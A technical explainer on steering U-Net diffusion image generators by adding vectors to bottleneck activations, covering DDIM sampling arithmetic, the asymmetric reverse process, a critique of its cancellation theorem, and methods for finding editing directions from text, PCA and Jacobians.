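# Activation addition in U-Net diffusion models: bottleneck edits, denoising timesteps and skip connections

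## How a U-Net diffusion model turns noise into an image

Activation addition, or steering, changes what a neural network produces by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. The network's weights do not change. In an image generator, the vector might correspond to a smile or to old age, and adding it while the generator runs brings that attribute into the picture. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2023) showed that this works in diffusion models, the type of generator that includes Stable Diffusion, by adding vectors at the network's innermost layer. Other groups then used the same layer.

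A diffusion model starts from random noise and repeatedly removes some of it until an image remains. In most of this research, the network that estimates the noise is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a small grid of features and then enlarges it again. Many newer generators use a transformer instead. The effects a steering vector can have depend on the arithmetic of each denoising step and on the layout of the U-Net.

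### Adding noise and learning to estimate it

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. It takes a clean image x_0 and mixes it with noise n:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) n

Each value in n is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The timestep t runs from 0, the clean image, to T, which is effectively pure noise. ᾱ_t is the share of the variance that still comes from the image. Because variances add, the square roots make the image and noise shares sum to one. Papers on steering often write ᾱ_t as α_t.

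Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) were the first to generate high-quality images with this method, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They set T to 1,000. Under their noise schedule, ᾱ_t is about 0.08 at t = 500, so the image is already more than nine-tenths noise, and about 0.00004 at t = 1,000. Generation counts down from T, so "early" in this literature means high t.

Each training step picks an image, a timestep and some noise n at random, mixes them by the formula above, feeds x_t and t to the network, and adjusts the weights so that the output comes closer to n. The output, written ε below, is an estimate of n. Ho and colleagues use one set of weights for all thousand noise levels, with t as an extra input. Each layer therefore has an activation of the same shape at every timestep, so a vector that fits the layer at one timestep fits it at all of them.

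### One denoising step

Once the network has estimated the noise, an estimate of the clean image follows by rearranging the mixing formula:

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε) / √ᾱ_t

One could stop there and call P_t the result. At high t it would be a poor result, a blur, because a great many different images could lie under that much noise. The sampler therefore uses P_t only to take a small step, and then runs the network again. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, gave the version of the step, known as DDIM, on which much of the steering work builds:

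x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} P_t + D_t, where D_t = √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) ε

P_t is the predicted clean image. D_t, the term that points back towards the noisy image, adds back most of the estimated noise. The whole expression has the same form as the mixing formula used in training, but with estimates in place of the true image and noise. In effect, the sampler separates x_t into image and noise, then mixes them again in slightly different proportions.

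In a 50-step run with the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, each step covers 20 timesteps. At t = 500, the noisy image is about 0.28 times the picture plus 0.96 times the noise. The step to t = 480 keeps the network's estimates of the picture and the noise and changes only their weights, to about 0.31 and 0.95. The network then makes new estimates at the next step.

Both P_t and D_t contain ε, so an edit to ε normally changes the next noisy image through both terms. The asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp) of Kwon and colleagues uses the edited ε only in P_t and keeps the original ε in D_t.

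The formula doesn't require the sampler to move between neighbouring timesteps, so it can jump 20 at a time. Song and colleagues found that 20 to 100 steps gave images comparable in quality to those from 1,000 steps. Kwon and colleagues report that a sample takes about 1.5 seconds with 40 steps and 40 seconds with 1,000.

DDIM involves no randomness after the initial draw of x_T, so the starting noise uniquely determines the image (*Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, 2026). If a steering experiment runs the sampler twice from the same noise, once with the vector and once without, any difference between the two images comes from the vector.

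The stochastic variant adds fresh noise at each step. It shrinks D_t to √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1} − σ_t²) ε and adds σ_t z, where z is a new Gaussian draw, so that the total amount of noise still matches the schedule. A parameter η controls σ_t. Setting η = 0 gives DDIM, which is deterministic, and η = 1 gives DDPM, the sampler of Ho and colleagues. The same trained network works for both. Song and colleagues compared them using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones in the feature space of an image classifier; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, DDIM scored 13.36 with ten steps and DDPM scored 41.07. With 1,000 steps the gap nearly closed, with DDIM scoring 4.04 and DDPM 4.73.

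Because the sampler is deterministic, it can also run backwards. DDIM inversion starts from a finished picture, estimates the noise in it, and uses the same two terms to remix at a slightly higher noise level, repeating until it reaches an x_T. Sampling forward from that x_T should then return the picture, and adding a vector to the U-Net's activations during this sampling edits a real photograph.

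Deterministic sampling is fully reversible only in the limit of very small steps, although Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) call it fully reversible in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*. An inversion step estimates the noise from the cleaner image, while the corresponding sampling step estimates it from the noisier one, so the two estimates differ slightly. The reconstruction error that Song and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 was roughly 5 percent of the pixel range with 50 steps and 1 percent with 1,000 (root-mean-square, calculated from their squared errors). A slight change in an edited photograph may therefore come from the inversion rather than the vector.

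### Inside the U-Net

A U-Net processes an image as a grid of positions, with several numbers, called channels, at each position. Its basic operation is the convolution, which computes each new value from a small neighbourhood of the old grid. The first half of the network, the encoder, alternates convolutions with steps that shrink the grid. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid again and outputs a noise estimate for every colour value of every pixel.

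The early steering papers mostly used models that generate celebrity faces at 256×256 pixels. The sizes below come from Kwon and colleagues' network diagram, and the last column is the product of the others.

| Part of the network | Grid | Channels | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 256×256 | 3 | 196,608 |
| Encoder | 256×256 | 128 | 8,388,608 |
| Encoder | 128×128 | 128 | 2,097,152 |
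| Encoder | 64×64 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| Encoder | 32×32 | 256 | 262,144 |
| Encoder | 16×16 | 512 | 131,072 |
| Bottleneck | 8×8 | 512 | 32,768 |

The decoder repeats these sizes in reverse order. At the bottleneck, each of the 64 positions covers a patch of 32×32 pixels and holds 512 numbers about it. The whole layer has a sixth as many numbers as the image, which is too few to specify the noise in every pixel. The decoder gets the rest of the information through skip connections, which copy the encoder's features to it at each resolution. Each connection concatenates the encoder's channels with the decoder's own, and the next layer computes with both. A vector added at the bottleneck therefore changes only part of the decoder's input, because the features copied through skip connections bypass the bottleneck.

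Kwon and colleagues chose to edit the middle layer because it has the smallest grid, comes just before the enlarging half, and receives no skip connection. They named the space of its activations h-space. The activation at one timestep is h_t, and a point in h-space consists of h_t for every timestep of a run. In the face model, h_t contains 32,768 numbers, so a point in h-space for a 50-step run contains about 1.6 million.

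Convolutions link a position only to its neighbours, so the U-Net also contains self-attention layers, which coordinate distant parts of the image, such as the left eye and the right one. In these layers, every position computes three short vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key sets a weight, and the output at each position is the weighted sum of all the values. The amount of computation grows with the number of pairs. Ho and colleagues put self-attention at the 16×16 level, where 256 positions make about 65,000 pairs; at full resolution there would be more than four billion.

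### Latent diffusion and text prompts

The face models take no prompt and generate a random face, so steering is one of the few ways to influence which face they produce. Stable Diffusion accepts text, and it also differs from the face models in where the denoising happens.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the design. A separate autoencoder, already trained and frozen, first compresses the image into a much smaller grid called the latent, and the diffusion process runs entirely on the latent. In Stable Diffusion, the latent has one eighth of the image's side length (Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025, *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*), so a 512×512 image becomes a 64×64 grid, with a sixty-fourth as many positions to process. The equations above apply unchanged to the latent instead of the image.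 After the last step, the autoencoder turns the clean latent into pixels.

The U-Net in Stable Diffusion versions 1 and 2 has four encoding blocks, a bottleneck and four decoding blocks, with three skip connections for each pair of blocks, twelve in all. In version 1.5, the U-Net has 859.5 million parameters (Wu and Summa, 2026, *SteeringDiffusion*). SDXL also runs diffusion in a latent space, but it has a larger U-Net and produces images of 1024×1024 pixels (*SDXL*, 2023).

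A text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. Cross-attention layers in the U-Net work like self-attention layers, except that the keys and values come from these vectors, while the queries still come from positions in the image. Each position can therefore take in information from the words that match it best. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, which pairs an image network with a text network. The two networks map pictures and text into a shared space, where a picture and a fitting description are close together.

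(This makes three encoders in one system: the text encoder, the compressing half of the autoencoder, and the first half of the U-Net. When Schaerf and colleagues write of an encoder block, they mean the U-Net's.)

Cross-attention alone often leaves the image only loosely related to the prompt. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training an empty placeholder replaces the condition for some of the examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with the condition and without it. The sampler then computes both estimates at every step and combines them. In the notation of *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), with y for the prompt, ∅ for the placeholder and s for the guidance scale:

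ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, ∅))

At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary estimate for that prompt. Above 1, the result goes past that estimate, farther from what the network would have predicted without a prompt. Schaerf and colleagues use a scale of 7.5 and 50 steps, which are typical settings for Stable Diffusion. Images made this way follow the prompt more closely, but *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the samples are less varied.

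Guidance looks much like steering, since it adds a multiple of the difference between the network's estimates under two conditions. But it acts on the network's output and needs a second estimate at each step to compute the difference. Activation addition acts inside the network, usually with a vector the researcher prepared beforehand.

### Adding a vector to the activations

At the chosen layer, the activation h becomes

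h + γv

and the remaining layers run as usual on the altered numbers. The direction v has the same shape as h, so at the bottleneck of the face model it holds 32,768 numbers. The strength γ is a single number. There may be a separate direction v_t for each timestep, and the product γv_t, the amount that actually goes in, is the offset Δh_t. Setting γ to zero gives back the original image.

Haas and colleagues took the bottleneck activations from a run that produced a smiling person and subtracted the activations from a run that produced an unsmiling one. They then added a fifth of the difference to the bottleneck while generating a third face, which came out smiling.

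Pictures like that are persuasive but easy to cherry-pick, so most papers also report scores. They often use the CLIP similarity between the edited image and a description of the attribute to check whether the attribute has appeared. Many use LPIPS to measure how much the image has changed overall. LPIPS passes two images through a trained vision network and measures how far the network's internal features differ between them. The CLIP score is somewhat suspect for Kwon and colleagues' edits because they also use CLIP to find their vectors, and a vector optimised to raise CLIP similarity will tend to score well on it whether or not a person would agree that the attribute is there.

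The idea of adding vectors to change an image comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator that turns a random vector into a picture in a single pass. Haas and colleagues trace the arithmetic to Radford, Metz and Chintala, who showed that adding and subtracting a GAN's input vectors produces the corresponding change in the picture. Later work on GANs looked for directions that control pose, age or gender. Diffusion models seemed to lack a comparable space. Editing the starting noise x_T, the natural candidate, works poorly. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimising it directly gave distorted images or the wrong change.

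A second line of work comes from language models, where researchers add vectors to the residual stream, the running sum to which each transformer layer adds its output. The term "activation steering" comes from this work, which Wu and Summa explicitly draw on to apply steering to Stable Diffusion.

Steering a diffusion model differs from steering a GAN or a language model because a diffusion model runs the same network dozens of times on its own output, revising the entire image each time. A GAN runs once per image, so the vector is added once. A language model also runs repeatedly on its own output, but each pass appends a token and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. In a diffusion model, a vector added at t = 800 changes the noisy image at the next step, which changes the activations there even before the vector is added again, and so on down to t = 0. The activations also shift because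 the U-Net's input goes from nearly pure noise to a nearly clean image. The same vector at the same layer may therefore have one effect at t = 800 and a different effect, or very little, at t = 100. Anyone who steers a diffusion model has to decide when to add the vector, as well as which vector to add and how much of it.

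## Adding a vector at the bottleneck during sampling

Adding a vector at the bottleneck changes the noise estimate ε, which enters both P_t and D_t. If the edited estimate is used in both, the two changes nearly cancel within one step. Kwon and colleagues argue that the edit therefore does almost nothing, and they designed Asyrp to avoid the cancellation. But the changes don't necessarily cancel over a whole run, and later work edits images without the asymmetry.

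### The asymmetric reverse process

At each edited step, Asyrp runs the U-Net on x_t and gets the ordinary estimate ε. It then runs the U-Net on the same x_t again, this time adding the offset Δh_t at the bottleneck, and gets an edited estimate ε̃. (A small trained network supplies the offset.) The next noisy image is

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} P_t(ε̃) + D_t(ε)

If the offset represents a smile, the face in P_t has a slightly bigger smile than it would have had without the edit. The sampler combines P_t with D_t, which uses the noise estimated by the unedited network. After the first edited step, both passes start from an image that has already been changed, so earlier edits affect D_t indirectly and its noise differs slightly from that of the original run.

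The second pass doubles the computation in an edited step. Kwon and colleagues edit only the early part of the run, roughly the first half for a smile, so a full run needs about one and a half times the usual number of passes. Because the encoder comes before the bottleneck, its output is the same in both passes, so an implementation could in principle compute it once and run only the decoder twice.

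Researchers still follow the rule of injecting into P_t alone. *FLUID* (2025) applies it to anonymise photographs by replacing the identity of a face, and *CASL* (2026), a study of interpretable features in diffusion models, reimplements Asyrp as a baseline. *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) follows the rule when transferring controls from a GAN into h-space, and gives the original reason, that D_t would otherwise cancel the edit.

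### The cancellation theorem

Theorem 1 of Kwon and colleagues states that, whatever shifts the predicted noise from ε to ε + Δε, the change in x_{t−1} is negligible if the sampler uses the shifted estimate in both terms.

The proof substitutes ε + Δε into the DDIM step and collects the terms that contain Δε. The sampler subtracts noise to get P_t, so through that term the shift moves x_{t−1} by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) · √(ᾱ_{t−1}/ᾱ_t) · Δε. It adds noise back in D_t, so through that term the shift moves x_{t−1} by +√(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · Δε. The signs are opposite. Now let β_t be the share of variance that noise takes over in one step, so that ᾱ_t = (1 − β_t) ᾱ_{t−1}. The sum of the two contributions is then

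Δx_{t−1} = [√(1 − ᾱ_t − β_t) − √(1 − ᾱ_t)] / √(1 − β_t) · Δε

The two square roots in the bracket differ only by β_t. If β_t is small, they are nearly equal and the bracket is close to zero. This means the sampler removes some extra noise and then adds nearly all of it back.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on how small β_t is. The suggested maximum in the proof is 0.001. In the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, β_t rises to 0.02, and *CASL* uses that schedule in its version of Asyrp, with 50 sampling steps. Each step spans 20 timesteps, which makes the effective β_t even larger. Calculated from the schedule, it is about 0.10 where image and noise have equal shares and about 0.33 at the start of sampling.

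A larger problem is that the theorem covers only one step. An edit takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and changes that are negligible at each step can add up to a significant one.

### What a shift adds up to over a run

Kwon and colleagues do not calculate the total, but it follows from the DDIM formula alone. Divide each noisy image by √ᾱ_t, so that the picture in it always has weight 1, and call the result y_t. Let r_t = √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t), the ratio of noise to picture. The DDIM step becomes

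y_{t−1} = y_t + (r_{t−1} − r_t) ε

A symmetric shift, which enters both P_t and D_t, therefore moves y_{t−1} by (r_{t−1} − r_t) Δε. An asymmetric shift, which enters only P_t, moves it by −r_t Δε. Both coefficients are negative because r falls as the image gets cleaner. For a given Δε, the asymmetric shift therefore moves the image in the same direction as the symmetric one, but farther.

In a step from ᾱ_t = 0.50 to ᾱ_{t−1} = 0.52, r_t is 1 and r_{t−1} is about 0.961. On the ordinary scale, the symmetric shift moves x_{t−1} by −0.028 Δε and the asymmetric one by −0.721 Δε, about 25 times as much. This ratio depends on the step size: starting from ᾱ_t = 0.50 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, it is about 190 in a 1,000-step run and about 10 in a 50-step run. In the last step there is no cancellation, because D_t is zero when the sampler reaches a clean image.

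Each symmetric movement is small, but the movements add up. Assume that Δε is the same at every step and, for now, that the network's unedited estimates don't change. The sum then telescopes: (r_{t−1} − r_t) plus (r_{t−2} − r_{t−1}) is r_{t−2} − r_t, and so on, until only the first and last values of r remain. A constant shift from t = 500, where r is about 3.4, down to t = 0, where r is zero, moves the finished image by −3.4 Δε. This total is the same whether the sampler takes 25 steps or 500, because with more steps each movement is smaller, consistent with the theorem, but there are more of them.

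The asymmetric total does depend on the number of steps. Over the same stretch, it is roughly −31 Δε with 25 steps and −590 Δε with 500. This may be why Kwon and colleagues have to shrink their offsets when they add steps. They train with 40 steps, sample with 1,000, and multiply every offset by 40/1,000 to keep the edit equally strong.

The unedited estimates do not stay fixed as assumed, because the network's input at the next step is the displaced image. In one extreme case, the network's next noise estimate includes the whole displacement. The sampler then shrinks the displacement with the rest of the noise, by a factor of r_{t−1}/r_t per step, until nothing is left at the end. In the other, the noise estimate includes none of the displacement, so P_t moves with it and the displacement survives.

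*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) works this out for a simplified model in which the training images form a Gaussian cloud. A displacement in a direction where the training images do not vary has no effect on the finished image. In a direction where they vary with variance λ, a displacement of x_t reaches the finished image multiplied by

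√(λ / (1 − ᾱ_t + λᾱ_t))

A displacement of the initial noise doubles by the end of sampling when λ = 4 and halves when λ = 0.25. Real images are not Gaussian, but Stable Diffusion behaves similarly. In *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023), displacements along a principal component of the sampling trajectory grew over the remaining steps, while displacements along a random vector decayed.

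To support their theorem, Kwon and colleagues added random noise to ε in both terms and got an image that looked identical to the original. But later passes should remove random noise whether or not the changes cancel within the step. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to a Δε that corresponds to a smile, which is one way the training faces vary.

Text prompts are a simpler counterexample to the claim that symmetric shifts have no effect on the finished image. A prompt changes the noise estimate, and ordinary sampling uses the changed estimate in both P_t and D_t, yet the prompt still affects the image.

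### Symmetric injection

Haas and colleagues found that symmetric injection at the bottleneck also edits images. They add the vector once and use the resulting estimate in both terms, which takes only one pass per step. All the edits in the main part of their paper use this method, including changes of pose, age, gender and expression. The same vectors had a stronger effect with Asyrp. When Haas and colleagues adjusted the strength to compensate, the two methods gave very similar images.

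That is about what the calculation predicts, but the comparison consists of side-by-side pictures without scores, for vectors found in two different ways. Most of the other edits in the paper also use the stochastic sampler, in which D_t is smaller and cancels less. In the step from 0.50 to 0.52, a symmetric shift moves x_{t−1} by −0.055 Δε under that sampler, twice as much as under DDIM.

The same choice arises in prompt guidance, where the two options have been compared quantitatively. Classifier-free guidance normally puts the guided noise estimate into both terms. *CFG++* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) puts it into P_t only and uses the estimate without the prompt in D_t. The paper shows that this is the same as ordinary guidance with a strength that varies over time. In the notation above, the factor is r_t/(r_t − r_{t−1}), the ratio of asymmetric to symmetric movement. *Towards a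 Golden Classifier-Free Guidance Path via Foresight Fixed Point Iterations* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) expresses both kinds of guidance as a displacement of x_t, and their coefficients have the same ratio.

Chung and colleagues also used LPIPS to find which pairs of strengths give the most similar images from the same starting noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with 50 steps, an asymmetric strength of 0.2 matched an ordinary guidance scale of 2.0, and 1.0 matched 12.5. These ratios, 10 and 12.5, are close to the one calculated above for the middle of a 50-step run, although that calculation used a different noise schedule.

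At matched strengths, asymmetric guidance gave a slightly better (lower) FID than symmetric guidance. On 10,000 captions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 got an FID of 12.75 with asymmetric guidance and 13.84 with symmetric guidance at the weakest setting, and 20.88 and 21.23 at the strongest. CLIP similarity to the caption was nearly the same. The asymmetric version spreads the strength differently over the run, which seems to help guidance a little. Nobody has shown that the same holds for vectors added at the bottleneck.

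The result also should not be carried over directly because the equivalence within a step is exact for a shift in ε, but a bottleneck vector reaches ε through the nonlinear decoder. Ten times the offset need not give ten times the Δε, and it may push the activations outside the range that the decoder learned to handle. Asyrp gets a large effect from a small offset, which could be an advantage for edits that need a lot of change. For a smile, symmetric injection with a larger γ seems the better choice, since it takes half the computation per edited step. A strength reported in one paper is therefore a poor guide to the strength to use in another, unless both inject the vector in the same way.

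### One vector, many images

A steering vector is useful only if it works on images other than the one it came from. Kwon and colleagues optimised an offset to make one face smile, then added it unchanged while regenerating other faces, which also smiled. They call this property homogeneity. For comparison, they optimised a shift Δε of the predicted noise to do the same. Even in the best example they could find, this shift changed the first face only slightly and distorted the others. Averaging the offsets from 20 faces gave a vector that worked almost as well as an offset computed for each face.

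These faces are all similar, roughly centred and seen from the front. But when Kwon and colleagues used a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, they found that a single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange each needed a different direction. They had to gather similar images before they could find a direction. Whether a vector transfers seems to depend on how much the images have in common.

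Scaling the smile offset gradually strengthened or weakened the smile. A negative scale moved the expression in the opposite direction, although training had covered only the positive direction. Offsets can also be combined. Kwon and colleagues added the offsets for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" in pairs and then all together, and the resulting images showed each attribute. Haas and colleagues combined four edits on one face, changing the expression, then the pose, the age and the glasses.

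The evidence for all of this is mostly pictures of a few faces. Neither group plots an attribute score against γ, so "linear" here means that a row of images looks evenly graded. Haas and colleagues did measure the average effect of five vectors. They edited 100 generated faces with each, repeated this ten times with new faces, and used CLIP to score the change in all five attributes. These are the results for vectors computed directly from examples with and without the attribute:

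| Vector added | Change in smile | Change in glasses | Change in age | Change in gender | Change in hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Glasses | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Age | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Gender | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Hat | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The averages were stable, with standard deviations of 0.04 or less across the ten repeats. A vector therefore has a repeatable average effect, although individual faces may respond differently. The glasses vector also changed the scores for age and gender about twice as much as the score for glasses. If the vectors for glasses and age both make a face older, adding them will make the face older than intended, even if the space is linear. CLIP's associations between attributes could account for part of this overlap.

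Sun and colleagues point out that adding a vector also usually changes the length of h_t. Even when the offset is perpendicular to h_t, the squared length grows by the squared length of the offset, so an offset half as long as h_t makes the activation about 12 percent longer. They cite earlier work in which such changes produced visible artifacts, and they instead rotate the activation, which changes its direction but not its length. The difference between adding and rotating hardly matters at small γ, because the growth in length depends on γ².

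### Random vectors

To test whether the smile depended on the vector's direction and not just its length, Kwon and colleagues replaced the smile offset with random vectors of the same length. The faces changed only slightly and stayed realistic. Random vectors three times as long produced various visible changes, but the faces still looked realistic. Random shifts of the predicted noise, equal in length to the smile shift in that space, severely distorted the images. The group also measured this difference by plotting image degradation against noise strength for both the bottleneck and the predicted noise.

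A random vector added at the bottleneck passes through the decoder, whose layers have learned to turn such activations into parts of faces, so the output still resembles a face. A random shift of ε, however, changes the pixels of P_t directly. Because Asyrp keeps the original ε in D_t, nothing in the same step removes the added noise, and the image soon contains more noise than the network's training images did at that timestep.

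Haas and colleagues are less positive about how much disturbance the bottleneck tolerates. They compared random vectors with vectors of the same length along the main directions of variation in h-space. The main directions changed the pose or the gender, while the random vectors made minor changes at first and then quickly degraded the image as the strength increased. The two groups used different injection rules and samplers, so their strengths aren't comparable, and they may disagree only about which strengths count as large. Both found that small random vectors do little, so the smile must come from the particular direction.

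### Comparison with fine-tuning

Kwon and colleagues compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, a method by Kim and Ye that fine-tunes the entire diffusion model for each attribute. They showed 80 participants a total of 40 sets of images, each containing the original and the results of both methods. Participants answered several questions about each set by choosing the better result. The table gives the share of choices that went to Asyrp. "Unseen" edits change a face into something outside the training data, such as a Pixar character.

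| Images | Clearer, less noisy | More natural attribute | More diverse | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attributes | 98.36% | 88.13% | not asked | 94.92% |
| Faces, unseen domains | 71.56% | 59.84% | not asked | 63.13% |
| Churches | 73.19% | 71.81% | 87.50% | 76.81% |

The 94.92 percent figure calls for some caution. It comes from many votes on only sixteen images, eight each for the smiling and sad attributes. DiffusionCLIP's developers had published no fine-tuned models for those two attributes, so Kwon and colleagues trained their own. They report tuning the settings carefully, but researchers rarely give a competitor's method as much attention as their own. For the unseen domains and the churches, they used the official models, and Asyrp's lead was much smaller. Asyrp's images had also been through a final phase of sampling with fresh noise, which sharpens detail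 independently of the vector and may have won Asyrp some of the votes for clarity.

On 100 images per attribute, Asyrp scored higher than DiffusionCLIP on directional CLIP similarity, an automatic measure of whether the image changed in the direction the text describes (0.921 against 0.813 for smiling and 0.956 against 0.811 for Pixar). Asyrp has an advantage on this score because its offsets are trained to increase the same quantity. DiffusionCLIP did better on all five face attributes in segmentation consistency, which measures how well regions such as hair and skin stay where they were. The gap was small for smiling (91.41 percent against 89.02) and large for Pixar (89.91 against 76.51). Kwon and colleagues argue that a convincing Pixar face has to change shape, which is fair, but the metric doesn't distinguish necessary changes from unnecessary ones.

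These comparisons show that adding a vector to a frozen network can compete with retraining the network, at least for attributes of the main object. Kwon and colleagues concede that DiffusionCLIP is better at changing the style of a whole picture, and that Asyrp seldom affects the overall style or the objects around the edges. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of the asymmetric rule, because the study didn't include the same edits with symmetric injection.

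## How the directions are found

The experiments described so far started with a known vector. Finding one is hard because the face model's bottleneck has 32,768 numbers, and nothing marks which combination of them makes a smile. Researchers have worked this out from text, labelled images, the model's response to prompts, and the statistics of the activations. When they use only the statistics, a person still has to look at the results and decide what each direction means.

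### Optimising an offset to match a text

Kwon and colleagues start with two short texts, such as "face" and "smiling face". The difference between their CLIP vectors, ΔT, stands for smiling. ΔI is the corresponding difference between the predicted clean image with the edit and without it. Training then minimises

L = λ_CLIP (1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)) + λ_recon |P_t(edited) − P_t(original)|

The first term is smallest when the picture changes in the same direction as the text. The second penalises every changed pixel, which discourages changes unrelated to smiling. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier work in which the directional loss edited images more evenly than a simpler loss that compares the edited image directly with "smiling face", and avoided mode collapse, where different inputs all produce nearly the same picture.

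λ_CLIP is 0.8 for most ordinary face attributes. λ_recon is usually three times the CLIP similarity of the two texts, so an edit with a more distant target gets a weaker penalty. For example, λ_recon is about 2.7 for smiling and 2.0 for turning a face into a Pixar character.

Kwon and colleagues train a small network that takes h_t and t and outputs the offset Δh_t, because they found that optimising a separate offset for every timestep takes many iterations and a carefully chosen learning rate. The network has two convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at each of the 64 positions. The training data are 1,000 photographs, which DDIM inversion turns into starting noise. The sampler runs from that noise in 40 steps, and at each step of the editing interval, training computes the loss from the current P_t and updates the small network. Because every step has its own loss, the gradient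 never has to be backpropagated through the whole run. One pass over the 1,000 images takes about 20 minutes on three RTX 3090 graphics cards.

For targets such as "zombie" or "Pixar", where keeping the person recognisable matters less, Kwon and colleagues trained on random starting noise instead of inverted photographs. They found that random samples allow larger changes but lose their original content more easily.

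The result is a function, not a vector, because the offset depends on h_t and differs from image to image. Averaging the offsets over 20 faces, as described earlier, gives a fixed vector.

The loss also permits any change that CLIP associates with the text. *CASL* shows, for example, that scaling the smile offset from −2 to 2 strengthens the smile but also changes the person's identity, hairstyle and gender. And every new attribute needs its own training run.

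### Finding directions without labels

To find editing directions, Haas and colleagues generate many random faces, store h_t for each face at every timestep, and run a principal component analysis (PCA) separately at each timestep. PCA finds the direction along which the stored activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The j-th editing direction consists of the j-th component from every timestep.

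Finding directions with PCA requires sampling and storage, but no gradients or training. In single precision, the activations from one 50-step run take up about 6.5 megabytes, so 10,000 runs would take up about 65 gigabytes. Haas and colleagues use an incremental form of PCA that doesn't need all the samples in memory at once.

The components included directions for pose, gender, age and smiling. Only the smile direction affected a single region, while the others changed the whole face. No component closed the eyes, presumably because closed eyes account for very little of the variation between faces.

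Joining components from different timesteps may cause problems. A principal component has no fixed sign, and the ranking can change between timesteps, so the third component at t = 500 may not represent the same attribute as the third at t = 480. The method works for the leading face components, which suggests that they change slowly over the run, but its success there gives less reason for confidence in the lower-ranked components.

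A direction in which the activations vary a lot may have little effect on the picture. Haas and colleagues' other method measures the effect directly by finding, for one image at one timestep, which small changes to h_t change the noise estimate ε the most. Adding a short vector v to h_t changes ε by approximately J_t v, where J_t = ∂ε/∂h_t is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every bottleneck activation. Among vectors of equal length, the leading right singular vectors of J_t make J_t v longest. They also change the predicted clean image P_t the most, because the change in P_t is a constant multiple of the change in ε.

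In the face model, J_t would have 196,608 × 32,768 entries, or about 6.4 billion, at every timestep. Power iteration finds the leading singular vectors without ever writing the table down:

1. Start with a random vector v.
2. Compute u = J_t v. This is the rate at which ε changes as the activation moves along v, and automatic differentiation gives it directly.
3. Compute J_tᵀu, which is the gradient of the inner product ⟨ε, u⟩ with respect to h_t while u stays fixed.
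4. Rescale the result to length 1, call it v, and go back to step 2.

Suppose J_t has two singular values, 3 and 1. Each round multiplies the part of v along the first singular vector by 9 and leaves the part along the second unchanged. After five rounds, the first part has grown by a factor of 59,049 relative to the second, and v points almost exactly along the first singular vector. To find several directions, the algorithm updates several vectors at once and makes them perpendicular again after every round, since otherwise they would all converge on the same direction.

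The directions that come out are much more local than the principal components. They open and close the mouth or the eyes and raise the eyebrows. Although each belongs to one image, Haas and colleagues could add it to other faces at the same strength and get a similar change. They also apply a direction from one timestep at all the others. With k directions from each of T timesteps, there are kT candidates for someone to look through. (Park and colleagues, working at the same time, analysed the Jacobian of the mapping from the noisy image to the bottleneck.)

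To find vectors that edit one region, such as the mouth, a user can supply a mask M that is 1 in that region and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm multiplies ε by M before differentiating, so it finds the vectors that change that region most. It does not penalise changes outside the mask, so a vector that also alters the background ranks as high as one that changes the mouth equally and leaves the background alone.

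Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, train a set of directions together, using an idea from GANs. They take the offset network of Kwon and colleagues and give it K output layers, one per direction. In each training round they pick a direction k and a strength s at random and generate the same image with and without that edit. A second network, the reconstructor, is trained jointly with the first to predict k and s from the two images. If two directions produced the same change, the reconstructor could not predict k reliably, so training favors directions that produce different changes.

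The easiest way to make an edit recognisable is to produce an unrealistic image. When Zhang and colleagues used only a pixel penalty to prevent this, their model of handwritten digits turned every sample into a fixed, meaningless pattern. They then added a discriminator, which learns to tell edited images from unedited ones, and trained the offset network to make the two harder to tell apart. After that, edited faces had an FID of 16.70, close to the 15.79 of unedited faces.

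The reconstructor needs finished images, so here the gradient has to pass through the whole run. To fit this in memory, Zhang and colleagues store only the noisy image from each step and recompute the rest one step at a time during the backward pass. They used eight RTX 3090 cards and 15,000 training steps for the faces.

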